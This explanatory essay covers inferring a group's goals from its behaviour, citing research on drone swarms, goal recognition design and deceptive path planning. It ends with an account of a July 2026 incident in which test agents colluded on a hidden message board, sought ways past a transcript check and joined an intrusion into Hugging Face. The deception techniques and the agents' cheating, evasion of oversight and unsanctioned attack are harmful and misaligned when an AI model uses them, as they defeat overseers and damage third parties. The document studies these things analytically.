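The index is 1/√G, or 2k^1.5/x₀, where x₀ is the size of the push. With k = 0.25 and a push of 10 metres, the index is 0.025, so an error of 1 in the record could hide an error of 0.025 in k, which is a tenth of k's value. With no push, the index is infinite.

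In the swarm, the intruder is another vehicle. It starts 100 metres behind the leader and 100 metres to one side, matches the swarm's forward speed, and drifts across at 2 metres per second. The followers treat it as an obstacle and move around it. These are the indices with and without it:

| Unknown | Steady flight | With the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's position | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Leader's velocity | 0.017 | 0.024 |
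| Preferred spacing, d₀ | 0.0062 | 0.0056 |
| Gain, α | 9,640 | 0.20 |
| Interaction range, d₁ | 20,000 | 0.011 |
| Damping, K | 100 | 0.19 |

The unknowns have different units, so figures are comparable only within a row. The intruder makes the last three unknowns recoverable but slightly increases uncertainty about the leader. The steady-flight figures for range and damping are exactly 1,000 times the scales that Gong and colleagues assign to those parameters, which suggests that the computation capped them and that without the cap they would be infinite.

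The improvement doesn't last. When Gong and colleagues recalculated the indices for a series of 100-second windows, the gain, range and damping became unobservable again after the intruder left and the swarm settled.

The index also describes only small errors. A preferred spacing of about 86 metres and a range of 120 metres would maintain exactly the same pentagon, because the followers 151 metres apart would then be out of range of each other. An observer can therefore infer the preferred spacing from steady flight only if they already have a fair idea of the range.

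### Why the running estimate failed

Gong and colleagues first tried an unscented Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of every unknown and corrects it after each reading. In steady flight, the filter found the leader's position and velocity and the preferred spacing. With the intruder present, all the unknowns were observable, but the filter often failed to find them.

One reason is that the filter has to reach the right values before the intruder leaves. Later readings contain almost no information about the gain, range or damping, so they can't correct an estimate that is still wrong.

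The interaction range is also hard to estimate, because it affects the flight only when the distance between two drones crosses it. Suppose the filter's estimate is 170 metres and the true range is 200. The filter compares its estimate with slightly higher and lower values. When two drones separate past 170 metres, these values lead to different predicted forces, which the filter can check against the readings. When the drones pass 200 metres, the real force vanishes, but the predicted force is already zero for every value near 170, so the readings don't show which correction would help. Even when Gong and colleagues gave the filter the true values of everything else, it corrected the range only when a distance between drones crossed its incorrect estimate.

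A batch method fits the whole record at once, so the order of the readings doesn't matter. Gong and colleagues first used steady flight to estimate the leader's motion and the preferred spacing, then held these fixed and used the intruder's visit to estimate the other three parameters. Over ten runs from different starting guesses, the average error was below 0.01% for all three. In the first step, the fitted damping was off by about 7 when the true value was 1, but the fitted flight still matched the record almost perfectly. This confirms that very different swarms can look identical in steady flight.

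The two steps took about four and seven minutes on a laptop. An officer could finish the first before sending in the intruder, but the computation grows rapidly with the size of the swarm. She would also need to know the number of followers and leaders and the form of the forces. The near-perfect fit shows that the readings were practically free of noise. Gong and colleagues also assume that the followers respond to the intruder with the same force as to one another. Under this assumption, a drone 150 metres from the intruder is drawn towards it, which is odd if the drone is meant to avoid the intruder as an obstacle.

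The closest thing to a goal in this model is the leader's course, which the observer could recover without any intruder. The disturbance helped the observer learn how the swarm would react to further disturbances, which is useful for herding it away from a depot. To learn about a goal or a tactic, the observer has to choose a disturbance for which the candidate explanations predict different responses.

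### Choosing what to do to the group

At the Naval Postgraduate School, Peltier and colleagues trained networks that could recognise an attacking swarm's tactic from 20 time steps. In their follow-up, they plan the defenders' paths so that the attackers' response makes the tactic easier to recognise. For each set of paths, they simulate the attack once with each of the four tactics and add up the probabilities that the network gives to the true one. If these are 94%, 80%, 70% and 90%, the score is 334 out of 400. An optimiser then adjusts the paths to raise the score, within limits on the defenders' speed, acceleration, spacing and permitted area. A score of 390 guarantees that the network gives the true tactic a probability of at least 90% in all four simulations.

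In one engagement, the defenders began by fanning out towards the attackers, and optimising their paths raised the score by 22%. With a network built from 200,000 simulated engagements instead of 24,000, the score reached 399 from two different starting patterns. Flying straight at the attackers generally worked worst, probably because the attackers hardly had to manoeuvre. Peltier and colleagues repeated the optimisation with one to ten defenders, so a planner can find the fewest defenders needed to reach a required score.

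These results come from a handful of engagements, and the attackers' responses were generated by the same simulator that the researchers used to train the network. An optimiser can exploit any mistake in a simulator. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different task, defending a valuable asset. When one model let destroyed defenders keep repelling attackers, the optimiser relied on these "ghosts", and 21 defenders seemed to be enough. Two models that reduced or removed the influence of destroyed defenders required 52 and 65. A plan for provoking a swarm could likewise depend on a response that real drones would never make.

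The observer can also change how much each option is worth to the agents. Suppose a drone is either a bomber, for which depot A is worth 4 more than B, or a scout, for which A is worth 2 more. If both follow the usual exponential rule with a sensitivity of 1, a bomber flies to A 98% of the time and a scout 88% of the time. Starting from even odds, the officer would need about 40 flights to identify a bomber with 95% confidence. If she withdraws the guns from B, making it worth 3 more to either kind of drone, bombers choose A 73% of the time and scouts 27%, and she needs only about 6 flights. If the change made B worth 10 more, both would almost always go to B, and she would need more than 1,000 flights. The change helps most when it leaves the drones nearly indifferent between the depots, because their choices are then most sensitive to differences in their goals.

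Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, turn this into an optimisation problem. The observer offers payments for certain actions in certain places, and the same offer applies to every type of agent. She chooses the payments that minimise:

H(type | observations) + c × total payments

H is the remaining entropy, and c sets how much she minds paying. Wei and colleagues show that, for two types she can observe perfectly, a shared payment cancels out of any comparison of how much each type values a given route. The payment can help only by changing which routes the agents take.

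Their main experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, red and yellow flags, and sensors that missed an agent 5% of the time. The five types of agent differed in how much they valued each colour of flag, how much they disliked delay, and how often they slipped sideways. The observer could offer payments in 20 of the squares. The best offer the algorithm found reduced uncertainty about an agent's type from 2.05 bits of entropy to 0.87, on a scale where 2.32 means complete ignorance. The share of agents identified correctly rose from 28.7% to 57.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Wei and colleagues chose each answer at random according to the final probabilities, so always picking the most likely type would presumably have done better.

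The method assumes that the observer knows what every type wants and that each agent responds optimally to the new incentives. It also deals with one agent at a time. For a team, the officer would have to work out how the bait changes the drones' responses to one another. Two bombers that can destroy a depot only by working together might both ignore bait that either would have taken on its own.

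### Deciding when to look

Watching may use resources that the officer needs elsewhere, such as a camera. In active goal recognition, the observer plans how to recognize the target's goal together with its other work. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) models this as a single planning problem in which the target's goal is a hidden part of the state.

In one simulation, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits for the observer to open it remotely. At each step, the observer can earn 10 points by working, use 2 points to see where the person is, or try a door. Opening the right door once the person has reached it earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100. The best policy is to work for the first few steps, when the person's position reveals little about their destination, and then look. If the person is waiting at a door, the observer opens it. If not, the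 observer works for a few more steps and looks again.

This policy earned 205 points on average. An observer that could see the person at all times without penalty earned 223, so a few well-timed looks were almost as good as constant surveillance. Ignoring the person earned 157, and only trying to help earned 68. The solver could not handle versions with more than about 6,000 states, which rules out most groups, but the lesson about timing still applies to them. An officer with one good camera should save it for the minutes when the intruder is among the drones.

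### Changing the setting in advance

Goal recognition design, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014, changes the environment before agents act in it so that they reveal their goals sooner. It usually aims to reduce worst-case distinctiveness, the maximum number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear.

In the airport hall, with its entrance at (2, 0) and gates at (0, 4) and (4, 4), this figure was 4. Now put a barrier on one square of the middle column:

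| Blocked square | Most moves before her gate is clear |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 |

With a barrier at (2, 1), her first move has to be left or right, and on a shortest route she will turn towards her own gate. Both gates are still six moves away, so the barrier doesn't make her route any longer.

But this works only if she takes a shortest route. If she is willing to take two extra moves, she could step left, walk up the hall, and step right to (2, 4). This takes six moves and leaves both gates two moves away. She could also have kept the observer guessing for six moves without the barrier, so in the worst case the barrier now achieves nothing.

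Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, therefore design for the way people actually move. They recorded 200 people navigating 6 × 6 grids on a screen. When tested on people whose recordings were not used for training, a model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of moves, and a neural network trained on the recordings predicted 84%. A second network learned to estimate the worst-case distinctiveness of any layout, which let the researchers search for good changes without solving every layout from scratch. On 13 × 13 grids, where the method could only block squares, exhaustive search took more than an hour for a single layout. Their method can also remove barriers, since opening a shortcut to one goal may separate the routes as effectively as closing a shared path.

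They then tested the redesigned grids on 200 more people, with up to 20 changes to each of 30 layouts. People heading for different goals generally shared the fewest moves in the layouts based on the learned model of human behaviour, and a Bayesian recogniser inferred people's goals most accurately in those layouts.

In the valley, a patrol might serve as the barrier by closing the pass shared by the routes to both depots. If the closure sends ten independent drones along separate routes from the start, the officer waits about 4 steps instead of about 19.

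A barrier of this kind shows where each drone is going but may not show which drones are on the same team. To find that out, the officer could delay one drone and see which of the others wait. In the example of four drones in two pairs, a drone was five times as likely to circle if it was ahead of its partner, so if she delays drone 4 and drone 3 starts to circle, that is good evidence that they are partners.

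### The price of a disturbance

A swarm that meets an intruder may infer that somebody is studying it. A previously indifferent group would then have a reason to mislead the officer, and records from before and after the encounter would not be comparable.

The group may adapt to being disturbed, even without any intention to mislead. Gong and colleagues treat the swarm's parameters as constant throughout the intruder's visit, and Kasumba and colleagues assume that people behave as they did in the past. But real drones might switch to a wider spacing when something flies among them, and the officer would then mistake their disturbed behavior for their normal behavior. She can partly check for this by observing the preferred spacing before, during and after the visit, since a lasting change would be a warning. However, the gain, range and damping could change as soon as the intruder leaves,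 and she would have no way of knowing.

The disturbance may also give the group a new goal. Peltier and colleagues' attackers already want to destroy the defenders, so sending defenders towards them doesn't change their aim. Drones heading for a depot might break off to chase the same defenders, and the officer would then identify their tactic correctly but lose the evidence about their destination. A surveyor's drones might flee, which would look like hostile manoeuvring to somebody expecting an attack. Bait does more direct harm, because the bomber that chose B on 2% of its flights chooses it on 27% once the guns are gone.

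A gentler disturbance reduces these risks but provides less information. In the example of the drone pushed out of its place, halving the push doubles the index, and repeating the push n times divides the index by √n, so four pushes of 5 metres provide as much information as one of 10 metres. Small pushes are easier to pass off as gusts of wind, but the drone needs time to return to its place after each one, and the officer may not have time for four before the drone reaches the depot.

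## How a group can hide its goal

A swarm that detects an intruder or a new radar may change how it flies so that the officer watching it learns less. But drones can also be hard to read for innocent reasons, and an officer who assumes every puzzling flight is a trick will treat surveyors as enemies.

### When concealment is deliberate

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses J. Barton Bowyer's definition of deception as the "distortion of perceived reality". Deception can take the form of simulation, which shows something false, as when a drone bound for A heads for B, or dissimulation, which hides something true, as when the drone flies up the middle of the valley.

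This definition describes an effect on the observer and leaves out intention, so it also covers a gusty wind, which can distort the officer's picture just as badly. Concealment should therefore be defined more narrowly, as behaviour chosen because it makes the observer's inference slower or wrong. Some groups are unintentionally hard to read, such as survey drones that weave to dodge trees. Others are designed to be hard to read. Still others change their behaviour when they know somebody is watching, such as drones that fly straight until a radar comes on.

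The test is whether behaviour changes when the observer's presence or knowledge changes. The officer could switch off her radar and keep watching through a hidden camera. Suppose the drones move towards their depot 60% of the time with the radar off and 52% of the time with it on. Once the flights are over and she knows where they ended, she needs about 230 moves to tell these two rates apart with 95% confidence.

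A change in behaviour isn't proof of concealment, because the drones may be dodging missiles. The officer can test for this by letting the operator find out that she has discovered the target. If the drones were weaving to hide the target, the operator has no reason to keep them weaving, but if they were dodging missiles, he still does.

The test can miss a group that is designed to be hard to read, because its software may run the same way whether or not anybody is watching. An investigator then has to find out whether the designers would have chosen the same software if they had expected no observer. Design records might show this, as might a comparison with drones of the same model sold to surveyors. A cautious group that always hides in case somebody is watching also flies the same way whether or not it is observed.

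### Plans that fit several goals

An agent can hide its goal by acting so that its record fits other goals equally well. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, compute such plans for a single agent. Their observer knows the candidate goals and what every action does, but several actions can produce the same observation. She keeps a belief, which is the set of all states the world might be in. After each observation *o*, she updates it:

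new belief = every state that some action could reach from the old belief while producing *o*

A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and the final belief contains, for each of at least k candidate goals, a state that achieves it.

In one of their examples, a robot faces a tower of four blocks, with B on C, C on A, and A on D. It wants to put A on B, and its decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer can tell whether the robot is lifting or placing a block, and whether the block was on the table or on another block, but not which block it is. In the shortest plan, the robot takes the tower apart and puts A on B in six actions. The observer can work out that the robot moved A last, which rules out both decoys. The 3-ambiguous plan continues for another six actions, in which the robot picks up blocks, puts some straight back, and finally stacks C on D. As far as the observer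 can tell, the robot may have just put B or D on C. Kulkarni and colleagues call such extra actions "time-wasting". Four of the six were unnecessary, since picking up C and stacking it on D would have been enough, but their search doesn't look for the shortest plan.

Finding ambiguous plans is hard in the worst case, because the planner must track the observer's beliefs as well as the state of the world. With *m* yes-or-no facts, there are 2ᵐ possible states and about 2^(2ᵐ) possible beliefs. On small Blocksworld problems with five candidate goals, the planner took 32 seconds on average.

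The guarantee also covers only the end of the plan, since Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives her observations after the agent has finished. A team of drones might use such a plan by landing at both depots, if the officer couldn't see which one they left a bomb at. If she can see the attack, the drones can only delay her recognising their target.

### Paths that mislead until late

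Masters and Sardina study how long a single agent can delay that moment. Their observer compares the cost of reaching each goal from the agent's present position with what it would have cost from the start:

cost difference = cost(present position to goal) − cost(start to goal)

The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most likely. A step is deceptive if the real goal is no more likely than some other goal, and the last deceptive point is the last such step on the path.

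Suppose the drones start 10 minutes from A, their real target, and 14 minutes from B, and the depots are 8 minutes apart. Write *a* for the cost from the start to the real goal, *b* for the cost from the start to the decoy, and *c* for the cost between the two. On the route between the depots, the two goals are equally likely at this distance from the real one:

β = (c + a − b) / 2 = (8 + 10 − 14) / 2 = 2 minutes

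At that point A is 2 minutes away instead of 10, and B is 6 minutes away instead of 14, so the drones are 8 minutes closer to both. If they move any nearer to A, the observer must favour A. If B were the real target, β would be 6 minutes, so the drones can get closer to their target without revealing it if it is the one nearer to their starting point. With several decoys, the smallest β is the limit.

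Masters and Sardina tested four ways of planning deceptive paths on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three decoys. Going to a decoy first misled the model observer at every check up to the limit, but it made the path 74% longer than the shortest route. A planner that avoided every position where the real goal was the most likely one did just as well with a path only 15% longer. This kind of deception can therefore add little distance, at least for an agent that knows the map and has time to compute.

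Ordinary shortest routes, which nobody had planned to be deceptive, also misled the observer in 78% of cases at the first check and 12% at the last. So an officer whose early guesses were wrong can't conclude from this that the drones' routes were planned to deceive her.

The model observer's probabilities depend only on the agent's present position and not on the path it took, a weakness the officer doesn't have. As Masters and Sardina point out, a person who watches an agent reach the decoy and carry on knows at once that the decoy wasn't the goal.

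### False evidence from a whole team

A team's goal may be a division of its members among several places, such as seven drones at A and three at B. Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, plan how a large team can keep its final allocation unclear. They assume that the observer expects fairly short paths with some randomness. For each possible allocation *i*, this gives a distribution of paths, Qᵢ. If P is the distribution of paths that the team actually follows, the team can exaggerate its movement towards a decoy by maximising:

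KL(P‖Q_true) − KL(P‖Q_decoy)

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per member in favour of the decoy. The team can instead aim for ambiguity by minimising the largest KL(P‖Qᵢ) over all allocations, so that its paths fit each one reasonably well. Either way, it must still reach the true allocation, so it deceives for a fixed number of steps and then takes the shortest paths.

For *n* members, the expected evidence for the decoy is *n* times the formula above. Pooling the evidence from many drones therefore makes an officer who doesn't suspect a trick more confident in the wrong target. Suppose ten drones are bound for A, but for five steps each moves towards B with probability 0.6 at each step. She is then 98% sure that the target is B. When they turn round, she needs about five steps to cancel the false evidence and four more to become 95% sure of A.

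The feint delays recognition by ten steps, but it also delays the drones' arrival by ten steps, because they have to fly back. When she recognises A, they are as far from it as they would have been without the feint, because her evidence, like that of Masters and Sardina's observer, depends only on where the drones are. The feint helps the drones only if she acts on the false evidence before they turn, for example by moving her guns to B.

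Chen and colleagues tested their plans on 317 people. Participants saw five sampled paths at successive stages and guessed which two of three sites the team would occupy. Those who saw deceptive paths scored lower than those who saw ordinary ones, especially in the earlier stages, and exaggeration worked better than ambiguity. Participants also tended to guess sites near the team's starting point, which a team could exploit when its real targets are far away.

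Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, describe existing methods for several agents as limited and propose one that replans every few steps. The planner gives each short candidate path a cost C, which combines progress towards the true goal with deception and can include a time limit. It then picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−λC), so a smaller λ makes the choice more random. For a team, it scores combinations of paths, and it can change the decoys while the team is moving.

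If each drone chooses among 64 paths (three moves, each in one of four directions), ten drones have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The planner would therefore have to work with subsets of a large team. Fang and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the goals and decoys of all the others, so an officer who captured one drone might learn the whole plan.

### What it costs to drift slowly

Drones can also approach their depot so gradually that their progress looks like chance. Suppose each drone lowers its probability of moving towards the true depot from 0.6 to 0.52. Each move then provides 0.0032 nats of evidence on average instead of 0.081, so an officer watching one drone needs about 920 moves to be 95% sure, instead of 36. But the drone gets only 4 steps closer per 100 moves instead of 20, so its journey takes five times as long.

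The same trade-off holds for any small bias. Write *v* for the drone's average progress per move, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The evidence per move is:

v ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)) ≈ 2v²

A drone that has to cover a distance L by a deadline of T moves needs v = L/T. Over the whole journey, it therefore gives away about:

T × 2(L/T)² = 2L²/T nats

Doubling the time available halves the evidence, and doubling the distance quadruples it. Ten independent drones give away ten times as much as one. For a journey of 20 steps, the figures are:

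| | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of journey | 100 moves | 500 moves |
| Total evidence from one drone | 8.1 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Total evidence from ten drones | 81 nats | 16 nats |
| Officer watching ten drones is 95% sure after | 4 steps | 92 steps |
| Warning before they arrive | 96 steps | 408 steps |

Drifting usually hides a lone drone until it arrives, since 1.6 nats is well short of the 2.94 the officer needs. It backfires with ten drones because, although she takes longer to recognise the target, they take so much longer to reach it that she has four times as much warning. To stay below 2.94 nats in total, ten independent drones would need about 2,720 moves each, while one drone would need only 272. If their batteries last for 600 moves, only a lone drone can hide this way.

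Drifting is also unreliable. Over 500 moves, chance typically carries a drone 22 steps one way or the other, more than the 20 steps it is trying to cover. Nearly one drone in five would end up on B's side of its starting point. A team that has to reach A within the same ten seconds could not attack by drifting, and any drone that corrected its course would give the officer more evidence.

The drones can avoid this disadvantage of large numbers by all making the same random moves, but the officer would then know that the 500 drones are a team. They would also need to agree on the moves without revealing them to the officer.

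### Signals that only teammates can read

Unlike a lone agent, members of a group often need to know one another's intentions, and anything a drone does to inform its teammates may inform the officer too. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* shows how an agent can exploit differences in what a friend and an adversary can perceive. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages out of four, and each of two factories, A and B, holds two of the four. Neither observer can tell one package from another, but the friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from.

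If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend. If it takes both packages from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two they are, while the adversary still has to consider all six pairs. With *n* candidate goals, the quality of a plan is:

goal difference = (goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) / (n − 1)

The second plan scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and the first scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If both observers had the same information, every plan would score zero. In three kinds of more complicated planning problem, the average scores were only 0.24 to 0.36.

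Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, consider a robot whose observers each see only part of its surroundings. They score a path from 0 to 1 by the average probability an observer gives the true goal, with earlier moments counting for more. When a friend's view only partly overlapped an adversary's, the robot could stay out of the adversary's sight. The friend's score rose from 0.438 for a straight path to 0.540, while the adversary's fell to zero. In another test, the friend could see everything the adversary saw, and the planner gave the adversary four times as much weight as the friend. Misleading the adversary lowered its score from 0.431 to 0.368, but also lowered the friend's from 0.442 to 0.369.

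Both studies have a single acting agent, but a drone's teammates are in the friend's position. If they see the same movements as the officer, they need knowledge that she lacks. Suppose the operator gives every drone the same secret list of random bits before launch. The drone that learns the target then signals it by rolling left or right. If the current bit is 0, left means A, and if it is 1, left means B. To the officer, left and right are equally likely whatever the target, so the signal gives her no evidence. But if the drones reuse a bit, an officer who saw where the last raid ended can work out the bit and read the next signal. The code also hides only the signal, so the officer can still watch the drones fly to the depot.

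### Hiding the leader of a flock

Simple swarms may have no secret code for sharing their goal. In the model of animal groups that Couzin and colleagues studied, the uninformed members learn the direction only from how their neighbours move. An observer who sees those movements can learn from them too, so a leader that influences its followers risks revealing itself.

In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) tried to make the leader harder to identify in simulated flocks of nine drones. Only the leader had the route. The others avoided collisions, matched their neighbours' velocity and stayed close together. The researchers used a neural network to identify the leader from five seconds of position data for all nine drones. On flocks they had tuned by hand, the network was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

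They then trained the flock and the detector against each other. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many trial solutions and varies them, adjusted 15 settings that included the leader's starting position. Once a flock flew well enough, the algorithm tried to lower this score:

β × flocking error + (1 − β) × detector's success

Here β sets the balance between flying well and hiding the leader. After each round, the researchers retrained the detector on recent flights, so the flock could not succeed just by exploiting the detector's old mistakes.

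After 50 rounds the method had found flocks that flew well and made the leader harder to identify. Zheng and colleagues show the detector's later accuracy only as curves, without a figure to compare with the original 86.9%. The leader did not become anonymous, though. A detector trained on flocks that followed a wavy route still did much better than guessing on flocks that followed straight or zigzag ones. Moderate errors in the position data reduced accuracy only slightly.

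Flocks trained to hide their leader tended to fly a little more slowly and less smoothly than flocks trained only to fly well. On straight and zigzag routes, the algorithm tended to start the leader at one side of the flock, so an officer who looked for it at the front would often pick the wrong drone. In one straight flight, the leader's speeds were indistinguishable from the followers', so simply comparing speeds would not reveal it. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a leader is harder to hide on straight routes than on wavy ones.

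Hiding the leader makes it harder for the officer to jam the one drone that knows the route or to tell which drone will start the next turn, but it doesn't hide where the flock is heading.

### When the observer knows the strategy

Hiding a goal often works largely because the officer doesn't know the strategy. Suppose a single drone moves towards its depot with probability 0.52, but she still believes the probability is 0.6. She will stop watching once she has seen eight more moves in one direction than the other, which takes about 62 moves on average. She will then be 96% confident in her answer, but it will be wrong 35% of the time. If she knows the true probability, she will watch for much longer and be wrong no more often than she meant to allow.

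A feint can fail completely if the officer knows how often the drones use it. Suppose A and B are equally likely targets, and the drones begin every raid by flying towards one of them. If they feint on a fraction *q* of raids, the depot they first approach is their real target with probability 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.1, she can be 90% sure that they are flying towards their real target. If they always feint, she can be certain that the target is the other depot. The drones hide their target best when *q* = 0.5, because their first direction then gives her no information about it.

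More generally, an officer who knows the group's strategy and applies Bayes' rule will do at least as well, on average over many raids, as if she had seen nothing. The group therefore can't systematically mislead her, though it can keep her ignorant. Masters and Sardina cite a similar point by João Hespanha, that an observer who doesn't know what to believe must decide as if she had made no observations.

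Ambiguous plans have the same weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the observer doesn't know how the agent computes its plan. An observer who did know could run the planner once for each goal and see which run matches the record. They suggest adding random noise to the planner, which prevents an exact match but may not be enough. If the noisy planner produces a record with probability 0.3 when the goal is A and 0.1 when it is B, an observer who started with even odds can be 75% sure of A. To keep her at even odds, the planner must produce each record equally often for both goals.

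Being told that a group is deceptive helps an observer much less than knowing its strategy. Chen and colleagues told half of their participants that the paths were meant to deceive, but this made no consistent difference to their scores. The warned participants could not know which paths were deceptive or what the team would do instead.

An observer can learn a strategy from repeated encounters. Yammanuru and colleagues warn that an adversary may learn to recognise a deceptive movement if the robot keeps using it, and suggest varying the decoys or switching between deception and ambiguity. Masters and Sardina restrict their claims to first or single encounters for the same reason. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study repeated encounters in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. Fang and colleagues' planner could vary its decoys at every step, but they too assume a passive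 observer who expects the best path.

Some evidence remains whatever strategy the drones use. Suppose their batteries last 17 minutes, and after 13 minutes they are 5 minutes from A and 3 minutes from B. They can no longer reach A, so if they attack either depot, it must be B.

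## Inferring the purpose of groups of language-model agents

An observer can infer drones' goals only from how they fly, but language-model agents also produce text. A language-model agent is a program in which a model of the kind behind chatbots chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next one. An observer with full access can see the agents' actions, their messages to one another, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OVERSEER could use overheard messages to track helicopter pilots, but it had no running account of each pilot's reasoning.

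An observer can weigh text the way the officer weighed moves towards depot A. Suppose an agent taking a test writes "I need to find out how this is marked" 60% of the time if it wants to fool the marker and 20% of the time if it wants the answers. Reading that sentence triples the odds that it wants to fool the marker. If the agent knows who is reading and so would write the sentence whatever it wanted, the odds don't change.

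### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

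OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises that report under the same title, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

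The investigators had two main sets of records. They recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from a copy of the board, plus a few thousand items they could not sort with confidence. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

At first the investigators had far fewer transcripts, about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a poor sample for estimating how many agents took part, because it was unlikely to include agents that stayed out of the attack. To test its coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

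It then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. When the investigators drew another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is the best estimate, but one untraced message in 100 is also compatible with nearly 5% missing. Some transcripts also have gaps or end early, so the investigators estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity itself.

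### Counting the agents that joined

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript in sections and flag any passage in which the agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly aided the attack. The figure of about 700 comes from this search. METR doesn't say how often GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong, but describes errors in similar searches. One search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another missed an agent that had falsified part of its own record.

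The share of agents willing to join was probably higher than the 58% given by dividing 700 by 1,200, because some of the 1,200 had presumably stopped running by the time the attack took off on 11 July, three days after the board opened. METR also looked at 533 agents that were on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

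Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never used the board, so neither figure describes a typical agent. The ones that found it had often been given an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and an agent stuck on one of these was more likely to look for another way to pass.

### What the agents seemed to want

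To find out why agents joined, the investigators looked at the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July. They had the model label the reasons in each agent's reasoning text, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
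| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely distinguish the first two explanations, because at least 86 agents must have had both reasons. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60 agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

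The 100 agents are not independent evidence either, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model. The agents had also been reading the same board and could have picked up its phrasing, and one classifier labelled them all. If that classifier tends to label any interest in a dataset as interest in the scorer, labelling more agents won't correct the error.

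The agents' ability to generate flags is better evidence of their purpose. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. An agent that only wanted the answer could have submitted it and stopped. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They had no way past that check, and METR estimates that efforts to find one made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack. Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

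As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running the check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had. An observer who saw only their actions, and assumed they knew how the test worked, would have struggled to explain why they kept going. She might well have concluded that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake. Their reasoning text explains their behaviour by showing that they falsely believed the check existed.

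### Rival explanations

The earliest public explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the same motive. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a similar explanation, saying that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks and acted to solve them. According to METR, the agents were trying to look as if they had solved the tasks.

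The two may be describing different days. The search for a way into Hugging Face began on 9 July, when the agent that had founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. That fits a search for solutions at least as well as an interest in the scorer. METR's 100 agents joined two days later and can't show what the first ones wanted. OpenAI's report also drew partly on METR's investigation, while METR did not see OpenAI's before publication or check its claims. (They differ on smaller points too. METR has one agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and OpenAI has it finding 14.)

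Malice is a poor explanation for the attack. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", and METR describes another that could have deleted or restarted the company's machines but held back. The agents also don't appear to have thought the attack was part of the test, though this is harder to rule out. METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for evidence of their beliefs, and found many agents acknowledging that the attack was out of bounds and none concluding that it was intended. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

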